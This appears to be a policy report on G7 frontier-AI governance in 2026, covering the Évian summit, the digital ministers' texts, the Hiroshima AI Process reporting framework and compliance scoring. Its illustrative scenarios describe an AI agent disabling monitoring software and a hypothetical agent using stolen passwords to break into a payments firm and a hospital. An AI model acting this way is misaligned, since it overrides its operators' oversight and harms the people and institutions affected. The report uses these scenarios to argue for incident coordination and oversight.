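There are good reasons to exclude it from some of the work. A realistic test of hacking ability contains examples of serious flaws and ways to exploit them, and a hostile intelligence service would learn from detailed results which models were worth stealing. G7 governments would also hesitate to discuss weaknesses in their own banks with a country they accuse of cyberattacks.

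But the exclusion weakens any rule that requires restraint. A commentary in Fortune (2026), published shortly before the summit, argued that no government can credibly hold back its own companies if China or another major AI power has not accepted a comparable commitment. If the forum required American developers to delay a risky model for three months, a Chinese competitor could use that time to catch up, and American companies would soon question the delay.

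The FSB's history also shows the risk of a narrow membership. In 1998 a working group of developed and developing countries proposed a similar body that would fully include the most important emerging markets. The Financial Stability Forum began the next year with a much narrower membership. According to Brookings (2016), many people had predicted the legitimacy problem that followed, and it weakened commitment to the forum's goals. The G20 widened the membership when it created the FSB. A commentary from the G7 Research Group raises the same problem about Évian, arguing that the summit left unanswered the question of whether a framework without China can have universal legitimacy.

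Many of the best Chinese models are open-weight, so a forum of democracies could still download and test them without China's permission. It could warn banks about what it found, but it could not delay a Chinese release. Members could also keep sensitive tests among themselves while discussing general matters with China, such as how to report an accident or what a developer should check before release. Carney's comparison with the FSB is consistent with this, since the FSB has long had Chinese members, but he would have to persuade allies who liked the idea partly because it kept China out.

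### Other places where governments could agree

Britain will chair the G20 in 2027, which gives it a chance to bring the United States and China into the same discussion. Andy Burnham, who replaced Keir Starmer as prime minister after Évian, told the UN General Assembly in September that AI would be at the heart of the presidency, according to Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Canada and the United Kingdom Renew Their Partnership on Artificial Intelligence Security* (2026). On 30 November Burnham's office set out plans for a "Manchester Compact", covering human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, and independent checks. Such checks would need agreed tests, so the compact could lead to the standards discussed at Évian. A text acceptable to all G20 members would probably be less detailed than one written by democracies.

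Axios reported in September that the United States and China had also agreed to a bilateral dialogue on AI and a channel for incidents. They could use the channel to warn each other about a dangerous model without first agreeing on how to test one, but the other G7 members would not be included.

Several other initiatives compete for governments' attention. In September, Carney backed the Call for Control of Frontier AI Models, a joint appeal made at the UN General Assembly, according to Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada. AAP's *Australia joins global calls to rein in AI expansion* (2026) reported that more than 20 leaders had joined what appears to be the same statement. At a summit in Barbados on 23 November, UN Secretary-General António Guterres urged countries to begin talks on a multilateral framework for AI risks, according to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global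 Ai Safety Framework* (2026). He leaves office at the end of December, so his successor will have to take up the call.

China is building its own institution. In July, 29 countries signed an agreement to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization, with a provisional headquarters in Shanghai, Brookings reported. If both that organization and a forum of democracies wrote standards, a developer in Brazil or Kenya might have to pass two sets of tests to sell in both groups of countries.

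Agreements between two countries are less ambitious but quicker to reach. On 13 October Canada and Britain renewed a partnership under which their AI institutes will share information on frontier models and evaluation methods. Sensitive reports can go through the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance that also includes the United States, Australia and New Zealand. The two governments also plan to develop compatible security standards and explore coordinated evaluations. The commitment on evaluations is weak, but both countries already have the institutes that would carry them out, and they could start by running the same test on the same model and comparing the scores.

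## The digital ministers' meetings of May and October 2026

The leaders at Évian gave the G7's digital ministers no task on frontier models, although in most governments these are the ministers who deal with AI developers. The ministers took up the subject anyway. They met in Paris on 29 May 2026, 19 days before the leaders adopted their statement, and again online on 20 October. The October meeting led to the G7's most detailed text of the year on frontier AI, but France issued it alone, as chair.

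### What the ministers agreed in Paris

In the G7's *Ministerial Declaration on Digital & Technology* (2026), the ministers recognised that AI can have design flaws and security vulnerabilities, and that malicious actors may misuse it for cyberattacks or to develop chemical, biological and radiological capabilities. They wanted a "pro-innovation approach" to these risks.

In their main new promise on secure AI, the ministers said they "will initiate discussions" during France's presidency, which ends in December, to make different methods of assessing AI risk easier to understand and compare. They wanted to include the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries that studies economic policy, and members of the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which connects government bodies that test AI.

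This work would be useful because officials cannot easily compare models that developers have rated on different scales. But the ministers did not promise to produce a common scale or assess any model themselves.

They also planned further talks between national experts on detecting AI-generated content. These talks may help improve a French open-source tool that runs several detectors on the same material so that users can compare the results.

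The declaration does not contain the word "frontier", although Japan's finance minister had named Mythos as a concern at the finance ministers' meeting ten days earlier. The ministers did not mention loss of control or ask developers to report incidents. The British government's page for the *G7 Digital and Technology Ministerial Declaration* (2026) lists "AI safety" among its subjects, but the declaration itself refers to "secure" AI. Security usually means protection against attackers and technical flaws, while safety also covers harm a model does without anyone attacking or misusing it.

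The ministers were even more cautious about energy. They expected AI to put growing pressure on electricity grids, but promised only to "strive" to support solutions and to share knowledge voluntarily. CP24's *Digital G7 reaches limited deal on child protection, AI energy impact* (2026) reported that they had only acknowledged the problem after months of negotiations. The University of Toronto's copy has two stray closing brackets in the energy passage. Negotiators often put disputed words in square brackets, so these are probably left over from a late disagreement about the wording.

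The ministers also welcomed a planned summit on competition in inputs to AI development, such as computing power, data, energy and skilled staff. France has since hosted the summit, according to the Autorité de la concurrence's *G7 French Presidency hosts Competition Summit regarding key inputs into Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

### The principles on protecting minors

The ministers made more progress on protecting children online. They agreed seven principles in the G7's *Common Set of Principles Defining a Safer and More Secure Digital Space for Minors* (2026). Under these, online services should check ages reliably but as unintrusively as possible, turn on protective settings by default and give parents easy-to-use tools. The ministers also called for preventing child sexual abuse material and crimes involving intimate images shared without consent, including AI-generated ones. The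 remaining principles cover digital education, risk assessment and cooperation with researchers and others.

In their most demanding sentence, the ministers wrote that the systems that choose what a user sees next "should not maximize minors' attention and engagement online". This would require large changes at many social networks. But the ministers let each country apply the principles in its own way, and they only "call on" companies to put them into practice.

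The British government announced the result under the headline *G7 nations agree first ever joint approach to protecting children online* (2026). The approach is the first only for such a broad set of harms, since the G7 already had a 2021 action plan against child sexual exploitation, which the principles refer to.

Much of the leaders' call on minors comes from this document. Its principles, which cover digital services in general, include the default settings, parental controls and age assurance that the leaders wanted in chatbots. The seventh principle calls for data sharing and "impartial assessment and evaluation of risks" to minors. The leaders' words about impartial evaluations very probably come from that principle, though Bitter later quoted them as if they applied to AI models in general.

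In May, France alone committed to starting discussions on a scientific initiative about the digital services minors use. On 20 October it proposed an international platform for scientific cooperation on the risks minors face online, Akinai reported in *Nihon Jiji Shimbun*. The five partner countries from the Évian lunch joined the G7 for that part of the meeting. Such a platform could, for instance, help researchers in several countries run the same study of how 14-year-olds use chatbots. The participants still have to discuss how to launch it. As of early December, the ministers were not known to have published the progress assessment that the leaders wanted by the end of the year.

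### The follow-up meeting in October

Macron had announced that ministers would meet in September to finish work on his platform for AI standards, and Politico also reported plans for a meeting that month. The online meeting of 20 October was probably the one they meant, held a few weeks late. Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications described it as a follow-up to Évian and to the May meeting, and no other meeting of the digital ministers since the summit is known.

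The Canadian Press reported that Solomon spoke with G7 counterparts on 22 September. This may have been part of a call to prepare for the October meeting, but no joint text is known to have come from it. If Macron meant the October meeting, the ministers did not complete the work, because they did not set up a platform for AI standards.

France's minister for AI and digital affairs hosted the October meeting. All the G7 members, the EU and the OECD took part in the discussion of frontier models. The Japanese ministry published the results the next day. Akinai based a detailed account of the chair's statement on the ministry's provisional translation.

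| Subject | Ministers' declaration, 29 May | French chair's statement, 20 October |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | AI systems and models in general | Frontier models and systems |
| Risks from the models themselves | Design flaws and security vulnerabilities | Cybersecurity problems, and unintended behaviour that could lead to loss of control |
| Misuse | Cyberattacks; chemical, biological and radiological capabilities | The same |
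| What developers should do | General encouragement of "responsible approaches" | Discussion of measures at every stage, including before release |
| Incidents | Nothing | A need for a coordinated approach to sharing information |
| Who adopted it | The ministers of all the members | France, as chair |

The main addition to the list of risks is loss of control, which begins with behaviour that nobody intended. For example, an AI agent told to make a program run faster might switch off the monitoring software that slows the program down. This does little harm on a test computer, but it could be dangerous if the agent ran part of a power grid and its operators could not shut the agent down. Public alarm about such risks had also grown since May.

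The ministers discussed how developers could find, assess and reduce risks throughout a model's life, including before it goes on the market. Early checks matter most for open-weight models, because a developer cannot recall copies that people have already downloaded. But France recorded only that the ministers discussed these measures. According to the statement, the members' domestic approaches were converging. However, the EU already has binding rules for developers, while the United States relies mostly on voluntary arrangements.

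France also wrote that the members needed a coordinated approach to understanding, identifying and sharing information about risks and incidents. The leaders had asked only the financial cyber experts to share more information. Governments would have to agree on what counts as an incident before they could carry out France's broader idea. If Canada counted a jailbreak only when someone used it to do harm, while Germany counted every one that worked, their figures would not be comparable.

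The chair's statement recommends that national institutions and existing international bodies do the practical work, with developers and independent experts cooperating voluntarily. It names the same testing network as in May, an OECD working group on AI governance and the Hiroshima AI Process reporting framework. It also names technical standards bodies, both international (ISO and IEC) and European (ETSI, CEN and CENELEC).

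Akinai argues that this choice suits Japan, which started the Hiroshima AI Process and can bring it to the discussions as it stands. A new institution would have started with a dispute over its design and leadership. Existing bodies can also start sooner. But no existing international body can make a developer report an incident or hand over a model for testing, so Canada still has a case for a new board.

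### Four channels and one incident

The G7 already has four groups of officials that could deal with a serious incident involving a frontier model. The groups, which France listed in a footnote, belong to different tracks, the parallel lines of work that ministers and officials pursue between summits.

The Digital and Technology Working Group supports the digital ministers. The Cybersecurity Working Group consists of national agencies such as ANSSI. The Cyber Expert Group belongs to the finance track, and the Ise-Shima Cyber Group belongs to the foreign affairs track. The leaders created the Ise-Shima group in 2016 in the Japanese region it is named after, and it discusses how states behave in cyberspace.

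In this invented incident, an AI agent built on a new American model is checking a software company's systems for flaws at eight one morning in Paris. It finds the passwords of the company's customers and uses them, although nobody asked it to. By noon it has broken into a payments firm in Milan and a hospital in Lyon, and both have shut down some of their computers.

| Channel | What its members might know at noon |
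|---|---|
| Digital and Technology Working Group | An American developer has reported that one of its agents is behaving strangely |
| Cybersecurity Working Group | Someone has broken into a French hospital and left technical traces |
| Cyber Expert Group | Payments from a firm in Milan have stopped |
| Ise-Shima Cyber Group | A hostile state may have attacked a hospital |

Each group knows something the others need. The cybersecurity agencies are looking for a human attacker. The diplomats may be drafting an accusation against a country that had nothing to do with the attack. The digital officials know that the developer could probably stop the agent by cutting off its access to the model, but they have not heard about the hospital and see no reason to hurry.

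France therefore raised the option of a dedicated high-level group to ease coordination between the tracks, including when a serious, fast-moving development affects several of them. In the example, its members could join a call at half past twelve and compare what they knew. The American member could press the developer to stop the agent, and the French member could ask the foreign ministry to hold back its accusation.

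Some of this coordination does not need the G7, since ANSSI and the French foreign ministry are part of the same government and can call each other. A high-level group would help most when another country held the missing information, or when several governments had to act together. It would also need people who could answer within minutes, so senior officials who met twice a year would be little help on that Tuesday.

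Even a fast group would depend on what the developer told its own government. If the company kept quiet until Thursday to protect its reputation, officials could only compare the symptoms. So the information-sharing part of the chair's statement matters as much as the new group, and both rely on voluntary cooperation.

After the American order in June, the allies had no obvious G7 group in which to ask about the sudden loss of Fable 5 and Mythos 5, because none of the four channels is mainly for export-control officials. The high-level group could also take such questions, and the United States could use it to warn the others before it next suspended a model, though nothing in France's description would oblige it to give notice.

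In the chair's statement, France presented the high-level group only as one of several options the members had considered, and no government is known to have announced its creation by early December. Akinai points out that Japan would have to decide which ministries should take part, because the four channels involve several of them. Most other members would have to make the same decision.

### The force of a chair's statement

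Neither a joint ministerial declaration nor a chair's statement is legally binding, but a joint declaration commits all the ministers rather than the chair alone. The ministers wrote the May declaration as "we", and the Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications' *Results of the G7 Digital and Technology Ministerial Meeting* (2026) confirms that the meeting adopted it. Any of them can therefore be asked to explain if the promised discussions on comparing risk assessments have not started by the end of the year.

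The October text commits the members to much less. In it, the French presidency recognised that frontier models' risks are inherently global, while the ministers mostly "discussed" and "considered". If an American official said in 2027 that the United States had never accepted the need for a common approach to incidents, France could reply that the subject had come up at a meeting American representatives attended, but it could not point to a sentence that the United States had adopted.

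The same Japanese ministry's overview of the May documents (2026) distinguishes a presidency document from those the ministers issued together. France's choice of format had precedents. The G7 Research Group's *G7/8 Digital Ministers Meetings* (2026) lists a British presidency statement on digital matters from November 2021 and several online meetings in 2023.

France is not known to have said whether it sought a joint text or, if it did not, why. The United States may have been unwilling to agree to the wording. In September it had briefly tried to stop Britain from testing new American models before the US government did, so a joint promise on measures before release would have been delicate. There may also have been too little time, since negotiators had needed months for the May declaration.

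A chair's statement can be more specific than a joint text because the other members don't have to accept every word. This probably helps explain why France could mention loss of control and incidents in October, when neither is in the jointly adopted May and June texts on frontier models or secure AI. The disadvantage is that the United States, which takes over the presidency in January, can ignore the French statement without breaking a promise, though it could also build on it.

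### What happened in November

French and Japanese officials continued the discussion in Tokyo on 5 November. They covered AI security and the protection of minors online, along with mobile networks and quantum technology, according to *Nihon Jiji Shimbun*'s report on the Japan–France ICT policy talks (2026).

The G7 foreign ministers met in Paris on 9 and 10 November. They could have discussed the high-level group, since the Ise-Shima Cyber Group is on their track, but they are not known to have done so. The long passages on Ukraine and Iran in the Foreign, Commonwealth & Development Office's *Joint declaration following the G7 Foreign Ministers' Meeting in Paris* (2026) do not mention AI. The closest subject is support for Ukraine's civilian defences against cyberattacks. *Nihon Jiji Shimbun*'s summary of the declaration highlights China's help for Russia, Chinese activity east of Taiwan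 and North Korea's abductions of Japanese citizens, and does not name AI as a theme.

France had more success outside the G7. On 9 November, the day the foreign ministers' meeting began, Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway signed a Paris call on AI safety and security. The *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (Prime Minister of Canada, 2026) repeats the point about inherently global risks from the October chair's statement and lists the AI meeting at Évian among the earlier efforts it builds on.

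The signatories went further than the G7's digital ministers. They committed to a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks, with common technical standards and particular attention to dangerous misuse and loss of control. They also agreed to publish their evaluation results in a standard format, except for sensitive findings, and to create a public collection of material such as testing methods. This is closer to the platform Macron described in June than anything the G7 has adopted, although he had spoken of democracies and the signatories include Bahrain, which is not a democracy.

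Eight of the 12 companies at the Évian lunch signed the Paris call, including OpenAI and Anthropic. Google DeepMind and Meta did not sign. Of the seven G7 countries, only France and Canada had signed, though the call remained open to others. The signatories promised to comply strictly with safety standards that national authorities set or recognise, under those authorities' oversight and with independent evaluation. The United States has more influence over OpenAI and Anthropic than any other government, but it has not promised to set such standards or to check that the companies meet them.

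## The Hiroshima AI Process and how Évian differs from it

The digital ministers built much of their 2026 work on the Hiroshima AI Process, which the G7 started in 2023 to agree on how developers of advanced AI should behave. The process gave developers a list of actions to take and, later, a public questionnaire about how they were carrying them out. At Évian the leaders turned to finance ministries, central banks and cybersecurity experts, and gave no instructions to the developers of frontier models.

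### How the Process began

In May 2023, a few months after ChatGPT had introduced generative AI to a mass audience, the G7 leaders met in Hiroshima under Japan's presidency. They instructed ministers to create a process by the end of the year for discussing the technology, and to work with the OECD and the Global Partnership on AI, an international group that promotes responsible AI. They suggested topics including copyright, transparency and foreign disinformation. A guide to the Process by Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications (2026) reproduces this part of their communiqué of 20 May.

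The negotiators took just over five months to produce a set of guiding principles, with 11 general points for developers, and a code of conduct that turns those points into actions. The European Commission dates the *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Advanced AI Systems* (2023) to 30 October. The G7 leaders welcomed both documents in a statement and promised to review and update them as the technology changed (G7, 2023).

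On 1 December the digital ministers endorsed a wider package, the Hiroshima AI Process Comprehensive Policy Framework. In *Enhancements and next steps for the G7 Hiroshima AI Process*, Habuka and Socol de la Osa call it the first package of its kind that the G7's leaders had agreed on. It contains the code, an OECD report on generative AI, plans for joint projects, and principles both for developers and for everyone who designs, deploys or uses advanced AI.

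All of this is voluntary. A company breaks no law by ignoring the code, although national laws may require some of the same things.

### What the code asks of developers

The G7's *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems* is for organisations that develop the most advanced systems. These can be universities and public bodies as well as companies. Its 11 actions fall into four groups.

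| Group | What developers should do | Actions |
|---|---|---|
| Risk and security | Find, assess and reduce risks throughout development, including before release; look for flaws, incidents and misuse afterwards; protect systems against hackers and disloyal staff | 1, 2, 6 |
| Openness | Publish what a system can and cannot do and how people should use it; share information on incidents with companies, governments and researchers; disclose policies for managing risk | 3, 4, 5 |
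| Content and data | Help users recognise AI-generated content, for example with watermarks; protect personal data and intellectual property | 7, 11 |
| Wider aims | Put research on reducing risks first; work on problems such as climate change, health and education; help write international technical standards and adopt them | 8, 9, 10 |

The G7 told developers which subjects to deal with but mostly left them to decide how much was enough. A developer could test a model for a week or for six months and claim to have followed the first action. The G7 asks for a "risk-based approach", which means stronger precautions for more dangerous systems. This is sensible, because a model that writes exploits needs more testing than one that translates menus. However, each company judges the danger of its own products.

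Some of the actions fit the events of June 2026 fairly well. Under the second action, developers should find and deal with misuse after release, and Anthropic did roughly this when it trained a classifier to block the technique from the Amazon report. But the G7 wrote the code for developers, and none of its 11 actions covers when a government may restrict a model or how much warning it owes its allies.

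### How the reporting framework works

For more than a year after publishing the code, the G7 had no system for finding out whether anyone followed it. In the Trento Declaration of March 2024, under Italy's presidency, it promised to create one with the OECD's help. Twenty organisations from 10 countries tested a draft questionnaire between July and September, according to the UK government's *Overview of the OECD pilot of the Hiroshima Artificial Intelligence Process*. The OECD opened the finished version, called the reporting framework, on 7 February 2025.

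To take part, a company must be based in a country that belongs to the OECD or the Global Partnership on AI, or that has adopted the OECD's recommendation on AI. China meets none of these conditions, so the framework does not cover developers based there.

The company then answers the questionnaire, writing as much or as little as it likes. The first version had 39 questions in seven sections, which covered identifying risks, managing them, reporting on AI systems, internal governance, labelling AI-generated content, safety research and benefits to society.

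A company sends its answers to the OECD, which publishes them in full on its website under the company's name. The OECD warns on its list of reports that it does not "review, screen, verify, or redact" them, and that the organisations alone are responsible for the answers' accuracy. Participants can receive recognition under a "HAIP Brand" (short for Hiroshima AI Process), but the OECD says this does not certify that they comply with the code.

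The OECD studies the reports as a group. According to its *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*, it planned to include reports received by 1 September 2026 in its next analysis. It encourages organisations to update their reports every year but cannot require them to.

On 28 May 2026, the day before the digital ministers met in Paris, the OECD launched version 2.0 of the form, which combines multiple-choice questions with written answers. It also separates companies into those that develop models, those that build applications with them, and those that only use finished systems, so that each can focus on the questions relevant to it. The OECD (2026) hoped the simpler form would attract more small and medium-sized companies, and said the form also took account of AI agents.

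### From the code to a published answer

In the first action of the code, the G7 asks developers to identify, assess and reduce risks throughout a system's life, including before it goes on the market. The OECD's *Reporting framework for the Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct* turns this into several questions. In question 1c, the OECD asks organisations to describe how they test whether a model or system is fit to move beyond development, for example through red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a model do something harmful.

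In its *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (April 2025), OpenAI said that it used both people and automated systems for red-teaming, and that outside organisations such as the American and British AI safety institutes also tested its models. It reported that before launching GPT-4o, it had given more than 100 outside testers, who together spoke 45 languages, access to different versions of the model for several months.

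OpenAI said who tested the model but very little about what they found. It did not state how many serious problems the testers discovered or how many remained at release. For more detail, it referred readers to GPT-4o's system card, a technical document about the model and its tests.

Anthropic's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) answers the same question in one sentence, which directs readers to the Transparency Hub on the company's website. A bank comparing the two developers would have to look for Anthropic's answer there, on a page the company could later change. The short answer does not mean that Anthropic tested its models less thoroughly.

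The next question, 1d, asks whether an organisation uses incident reports, including those from other organisations, to help identify risks. It allows only a yes or a no, and both companies answered yes. Readers can easily compare these answers but learn almost nothing from them, because a company that had once read a competitor's incident report could answer yes, as could one with a team that studied every report it could find.

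### Who has taken part

The OECD's list gives a publication date for every report, which makes it possible to follow participation over time.

| Date | Organisations with a published report |
|---|---|
| 23 April 2025 | 19 |
| 29 December 2025 | 25 |
| 2 October 2026 | 31 under version 2.0 |
| 19 November 2026 | 35 under version 2.0 |

Version 2.0 started a new count. Its 31 organisations comprise 16 of the earlier 25, which had reported again by 2 October, and 15 new ones. Nine of the new ones were French, probably partly because of France's presidency. Japan had seven of the 31, the same number as in the first round, as Akinai noted in *Nihon Jiji Shimbun*.

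OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and, it appears, Google have reported under both versions, but Meta has not reported under either. The list also includes RATP, which runs much of the public transport in Paris, and Fayston Preparatory School in South Korea, so an increase in reports does not necessarily mean more reports from frontier developers. No organisation listed under Britain or Italy, both G7 members, has reported under either version.

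When the OECD launched version 2.0, it named more than 50 organisations that had pledged to complete the new form, but only about 20 of them had done so by 19 November. Mistral AI, whose chief executive was at the Évian lunch, was among those that had not.

Governments support the Process through the Hiroshima AI Process Friends Group, which Japan launched in May 2024. More than 49 countries and regions had joined by then, according to Digital Watch's *The Hiroshima AI Process Friends Group kicks off*. The Hiroshima AI Process Friends Group (2026) put its membership at 66 in March 2026, a figure that Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs also gives. By August the group had 69 countries and the EU, according to Akinai, citing a list from the Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications.

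Joining the Friends Group is a light commitment to support the "spirit" of the Process. The 31 organisations that had reported by 2 October came from only nine countries, so most governments in the group had no company or institution that had reported.

Thirty-four of the group's members met in Tokyo in March 2026, according to Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications' *Outcome of the Second In-Person Meeting* (2026). They announced a plan for the following year that includes workshops on the reporting framework. Japan and Singapore also plan to study how well the framework fits with national rules, according to the ministry's summary of the plan. If the two fit well, a company could save work by using the same information for both.

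### What studies of the reports have found

The OECD's *How are AI developers managing risks?* (2025) examined the first 20 reports. Many organisations described red-teaming, and some used AI tools to help test their systems. Larger technology companies tended to have more advanced evaluation methods and to pay more attention to risks to society as a whole. Developers of very capable models had set thresholds at which they would add safeguards. Methods for marking AI-generated content were much less developed, and mainly larger companies were trying them out.

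According to the OECD's *G7 AI transparency reporting*, some companies found that reporting helped them internally because their technical, legal and executive staff had to agree on who was responsible for what. This benefit does not depend on anyone outside the company reading the report.

Bogen, Kerry and colleagues were more critical in *The HAIP Reporting Framework* (2026). They read the 24 reports available in late November 2025, received 110 survey responses and interviewed people who had designed the framework or worked for AI companies and civil society groups. The reports ranged from 9 to 60 pages, and a third relied heavily on links to other documents. Thirteen organisations described company-wide practices, one concentrated on particular models and 10 mixed the two.

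The researchers also found that most organisations did not clearly separate their current practices from their plans. They described their safety tests but rarely gave figures such as error rates. The developers of the underlying models sometimes gave less detail than others, although they face the most public scrutiny and have the most resources to write detailed reports. Bogen and colleagues suggest that these companies prefer to control what the public sees by publishing their own documents.

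Some of this variation came from the questionnaire, as *A hint of an AI ‘Brussels effect’?* (Hersey, 2025) also notes. Open questions can be answered in different ways, and the first version let organisations choose the scope and length of their answers.

Both studies relied mainly on what organisations wrote about themselves. The OECD could establish that many companies reported red-teaming, but not how well they did it. The organisations had also volunteered, so their practices may be better than those of companies that did not take part. The survey by Bogen and colleagues included people outside the participating organisations, but researchers were the largest group among those who gave an affiliation. About half of the respondents knew of the framework but not in detail, which probably overstates how familiar it is to companies that use AI.

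### Whether unchecked reports are worth having

The obvious criticism is that a careless developer can decline to take part, or can submit a flattering report, and faces no inspection or fine either way. A government cannot rely on a developer's own unchecked report to judge whether a model is dangerous.

In its announcement of version 2.0, the OECD (2026) argues that the reports give people comparable information, which builds trust and makes companies more accountable. A hospital choosing between two suppliers could see which uses outside testers, and a small developer could copy a good method from a larger one. Journalists and former employees who knew that a company was doing something other than what it reported would also have a specific public statement to challenge.

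The claim that companies' reports could be compared was weak under version 1. A reader could not easily compare one company's general policy with another's account of a single model, or a full answer with a link. The multiple-choice questions in version 2.0 should help, but the two yes answers to question 1d show how little a simple answer can reveal. The written parts of the new reports will therefore matter at least as much as the multiple-choice answers.

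Comparable answers can still be false. Bogen and colleagues recommend that companies state which parts of a report an independent auditor has examined, who did the work and what they found. Readers would then know which claims rest only on the company's word. They also suggest that governments could take good reports into account when buying AI systems or funding projects, which would give companies a stronger reason to take part.

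Participants strongly oppose any ranking of the reports, arguing that it could punish honesty. They have a point as long as nobody checks the answers, because a company that admits its tests missed a serious flaw would rank below one that hides the same failure. Independent audits would weaken this objection by making such failures harder to hide.

Even an honest and detailed report would have been of limited use in the dispute over Fable 5. Officials had to decide within days whether a specific jailbreak made the model too dangerous. The questionnaire mostly covers an organisation's general practices, and companies answer it about once a year. Officials could have learned from the answers whether Anthropic had a process for dealing with jailbreaks, but not how serious this one was.

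### Hiroshima and Évian compared

| | Hiroshima AI Process | Évian passage on frontier AI |
|---|---|---|
| Who is addressed | Developers of advanced AI systems | Finance ministers, central bank governors, financial cyber experts and cybersecurity agencies |
| What is asked | Test systems, reduce risks, protect models, publish information and report incidents | Discuss AI's risks and opportunities, share information and identify best practices |
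| Level of detail | 11 actions, with 39 questions about them in the first questionnaire | Three sentences |
| Monitoring | Voluntary public reports that nobody verifies | None |
| Participants | The G7, a Friends Group of 69 countries and the EU, and 35 organisations with reports under version 2.0 | The G7, with support from Egypt, Kenya and South Korea for the whole growth statement |
| Lasting machinery | The OECD's reporting framework, the Friends Group and a community of partner organisations | No new body; the work goes to existing groups |
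| Problem it answered | Generative AI was spreading quickly, and governments had few shared expectations of its developers | Frontier models could find software flaws and affect banks, productivity and jobs |

It is a little unfair to Évian to compare one paragraph with three years of work. The Hiroshima leaders' first text on generative AI was also short and also asked ministers to hold discussions. In May 2023 it was not clear that those discussions would lead to a code of conduct, let alone a reporting system.

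But the leaders made that outcome more likely in 2023 by naming a new process, choosing a G7 working group to run it and setting ministers an end-of-year deadline. The Évian leaders did none of these things for frontier models. The Hiroshima negotiators finished their code just over five months after their summit. By the same point after Évian, in late November 2026, the finance ministers had discussed frontier models and planned exercises, but the G7 had adopted no new joint rules or guidance on the models.

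The two efforts could still support each other. Suppose a developer discovers that its new model can break into a payment program used by banks in several countries. Under the fourth action of the Hiroshima code, it should responsibly share what it knows with others, including governments. Under the Évian request, the Cyber Expert Group could then pass the warning between finance ministries and central banks. The officials need the developer's information, and the developer has no easy way to reach every bank supervisor in the G7.

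The leaders did not make this connection at Évian, and neither arrangement requires the developer to report the discovery.

### Hiroshima in the ministers' 2026 texts

Unlike the leaders, the G7 digital ministers still referred to the Hiroshima process. In their Paris declaration of 29 May, they praised the revised reporting framework as a "key multi-stakeholder platform" for making methods of assessing and reporting AI risks more consistent. They also welcomed the Friends Group's 2026 plan and its expansion among developing countries.

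In its October chair's statement, France again cited the Process, describing the discussions on closer cooperation as building on it and on the Paris declaration. The ministers also discussed what developers could do at every stage of a model's life, which is the subject of the code's first action.

Japan's minister for internal affairs and communications, Hisayuki Fujii, told the October meeting that the Process had to respond quickly to new risks and advances in technology, Akinai reported. The OECD updated the questionnaire in May 2026. As of December 2026, the G7 is not known to have revised the code itself, although its leaders promised in 2023 to keep it up to date. The G7 wrote the code's 11 actions for developers more than two years before Mythos.

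## Earlier G7 leaders' promises on AI and how far they were kept

G7 leaders made promises about AI before the Hiroshima process began and made others alongside it. These mostly concerned jobs, research, small companies and energy rather than the conduct of AI developers. The G7 Research Group has scored compliance with a few of them, mostly above 85%, but a government could earn full marks with fairly modest actions.

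### Charlevoix, Biarritz and the Global Partnership on AI

The leaders first discussed AI at Taormina, Italy, in 2017, according to the *2019 G7 Biarritz Summit Final Compliance Report* (Byrd, 2020). They made their first AI commitments a year later in Charlevoix, Canada, where they adopted a "Common Vision for the Future of Artificial Intelligence". *G7 AI Governance* (Kirton, 2025) counts 24 AI commitments at that summit, 21 of them about risks. Trump, then in his first term, supported the commitments.

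One promise the leaders made at Charlevoix was to promote retraining for new jobs, especially for people at risk of being left out. The G7 Research Group assessed only this one of the 24 promises, and gave the members 75% for it. The score suggests that most governments did something and several fell short, but it doesn't measure how many people found work as a result.

At Biarritz, France, in 2019, the leaders made one promise on AI, which was to "continue to explore ways" to advance their work, share research and best practices, and bring international initiatives together. The wording was vague, but the promise led to the Global Partnership on AI, which brings policymakers together with experts from industry and universities. Macron and Justin Trudeau, then Canada's prime minister, established it on 26 August with several other countries and the OECD.

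Eleven days later, ministers announced a centre in Montreal to support the Partnership, funded by Canada, the host of the previous summit, rather than by the G7 as a whole. The federal government promised C$10 million over five years and Quebec another C$5 million, Byrd reports.

From 2020 to 2022, the leaders made only one promise on AI. In Cornwall, England, in 2021, they promised to "rally all partners" around an open and human-centred approach to AI before the Partnership's summit in Paris. The Partnership nevertheless continued, and the leaders named it as a partner in their work again in 2023 and 2025.

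### Apulia and Kananaskis

At their 2024 summit in Apulia, Italy, the leaders made 25 commitments on AI. They asked their labour ministers for an action plan on using AI at work, to support decent jobs and retraining. They had the plan by the following summer but had largely yet to carry it out. They then promised to do so and to add a voluntary collection of best practices.

Under Carney, the 2025 summit in Kananaskis concentrated on getting more people and organisations to use AI. In their statement on AI for prosperity, the G7 leaders (2025) wanted small companies to go from "AI-aware" to "AI-powered". Kirton finds 47 commitments in the statement, only eight of which recognised any risk.

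The leaders also told ministers to deliver a work plan on AI and energy before the end of 2025, and the energy ministers produced one in Toronto at the end of October. The leaders promised a "blueprint" to help small companies adopt AI, and the G7 industry and digital ministers (2025) presented it in Montréal on 9 December.

These promises were specific, and anyone can check that the documents exist, but their effects are harder to find. The digital ministers and leaders added little in 2026 on AI's demand for electricity.

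### How the Research Group scores a promise

The G7 Research Group cannot check every promise, so it selects about 20 from each summit. Its volunteer analysts search public sources for what each member has done since the day after the summit. They score the seven countries and the EU separately:

- **+1** for full compliance
- **0** for partial compliance or work in progress
- **−1** for no compliance, or for action against the promise

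The analysts average the eight scores and convert the result into a percentage by adding 1, dividing by 2 and multiplying by 100. For example, if six members get +1 and two get 0, the average is 6 ÷ 8 = 0.75, which converts to (0.75 + 1) ÷ 2 = 0.875, or 87.5%.

At the 2025 Kananaskis summit, G7 leaders promised to sustain investment in programmes that help small companies adopt AI. The *2025 G7 Kananaskis Summit Final Compliance Report* (van Nieuwstadt and Goheen, 2026) gives Japan and the United States a score of 0 and every other member +1, and rounds the overall result to 88%.

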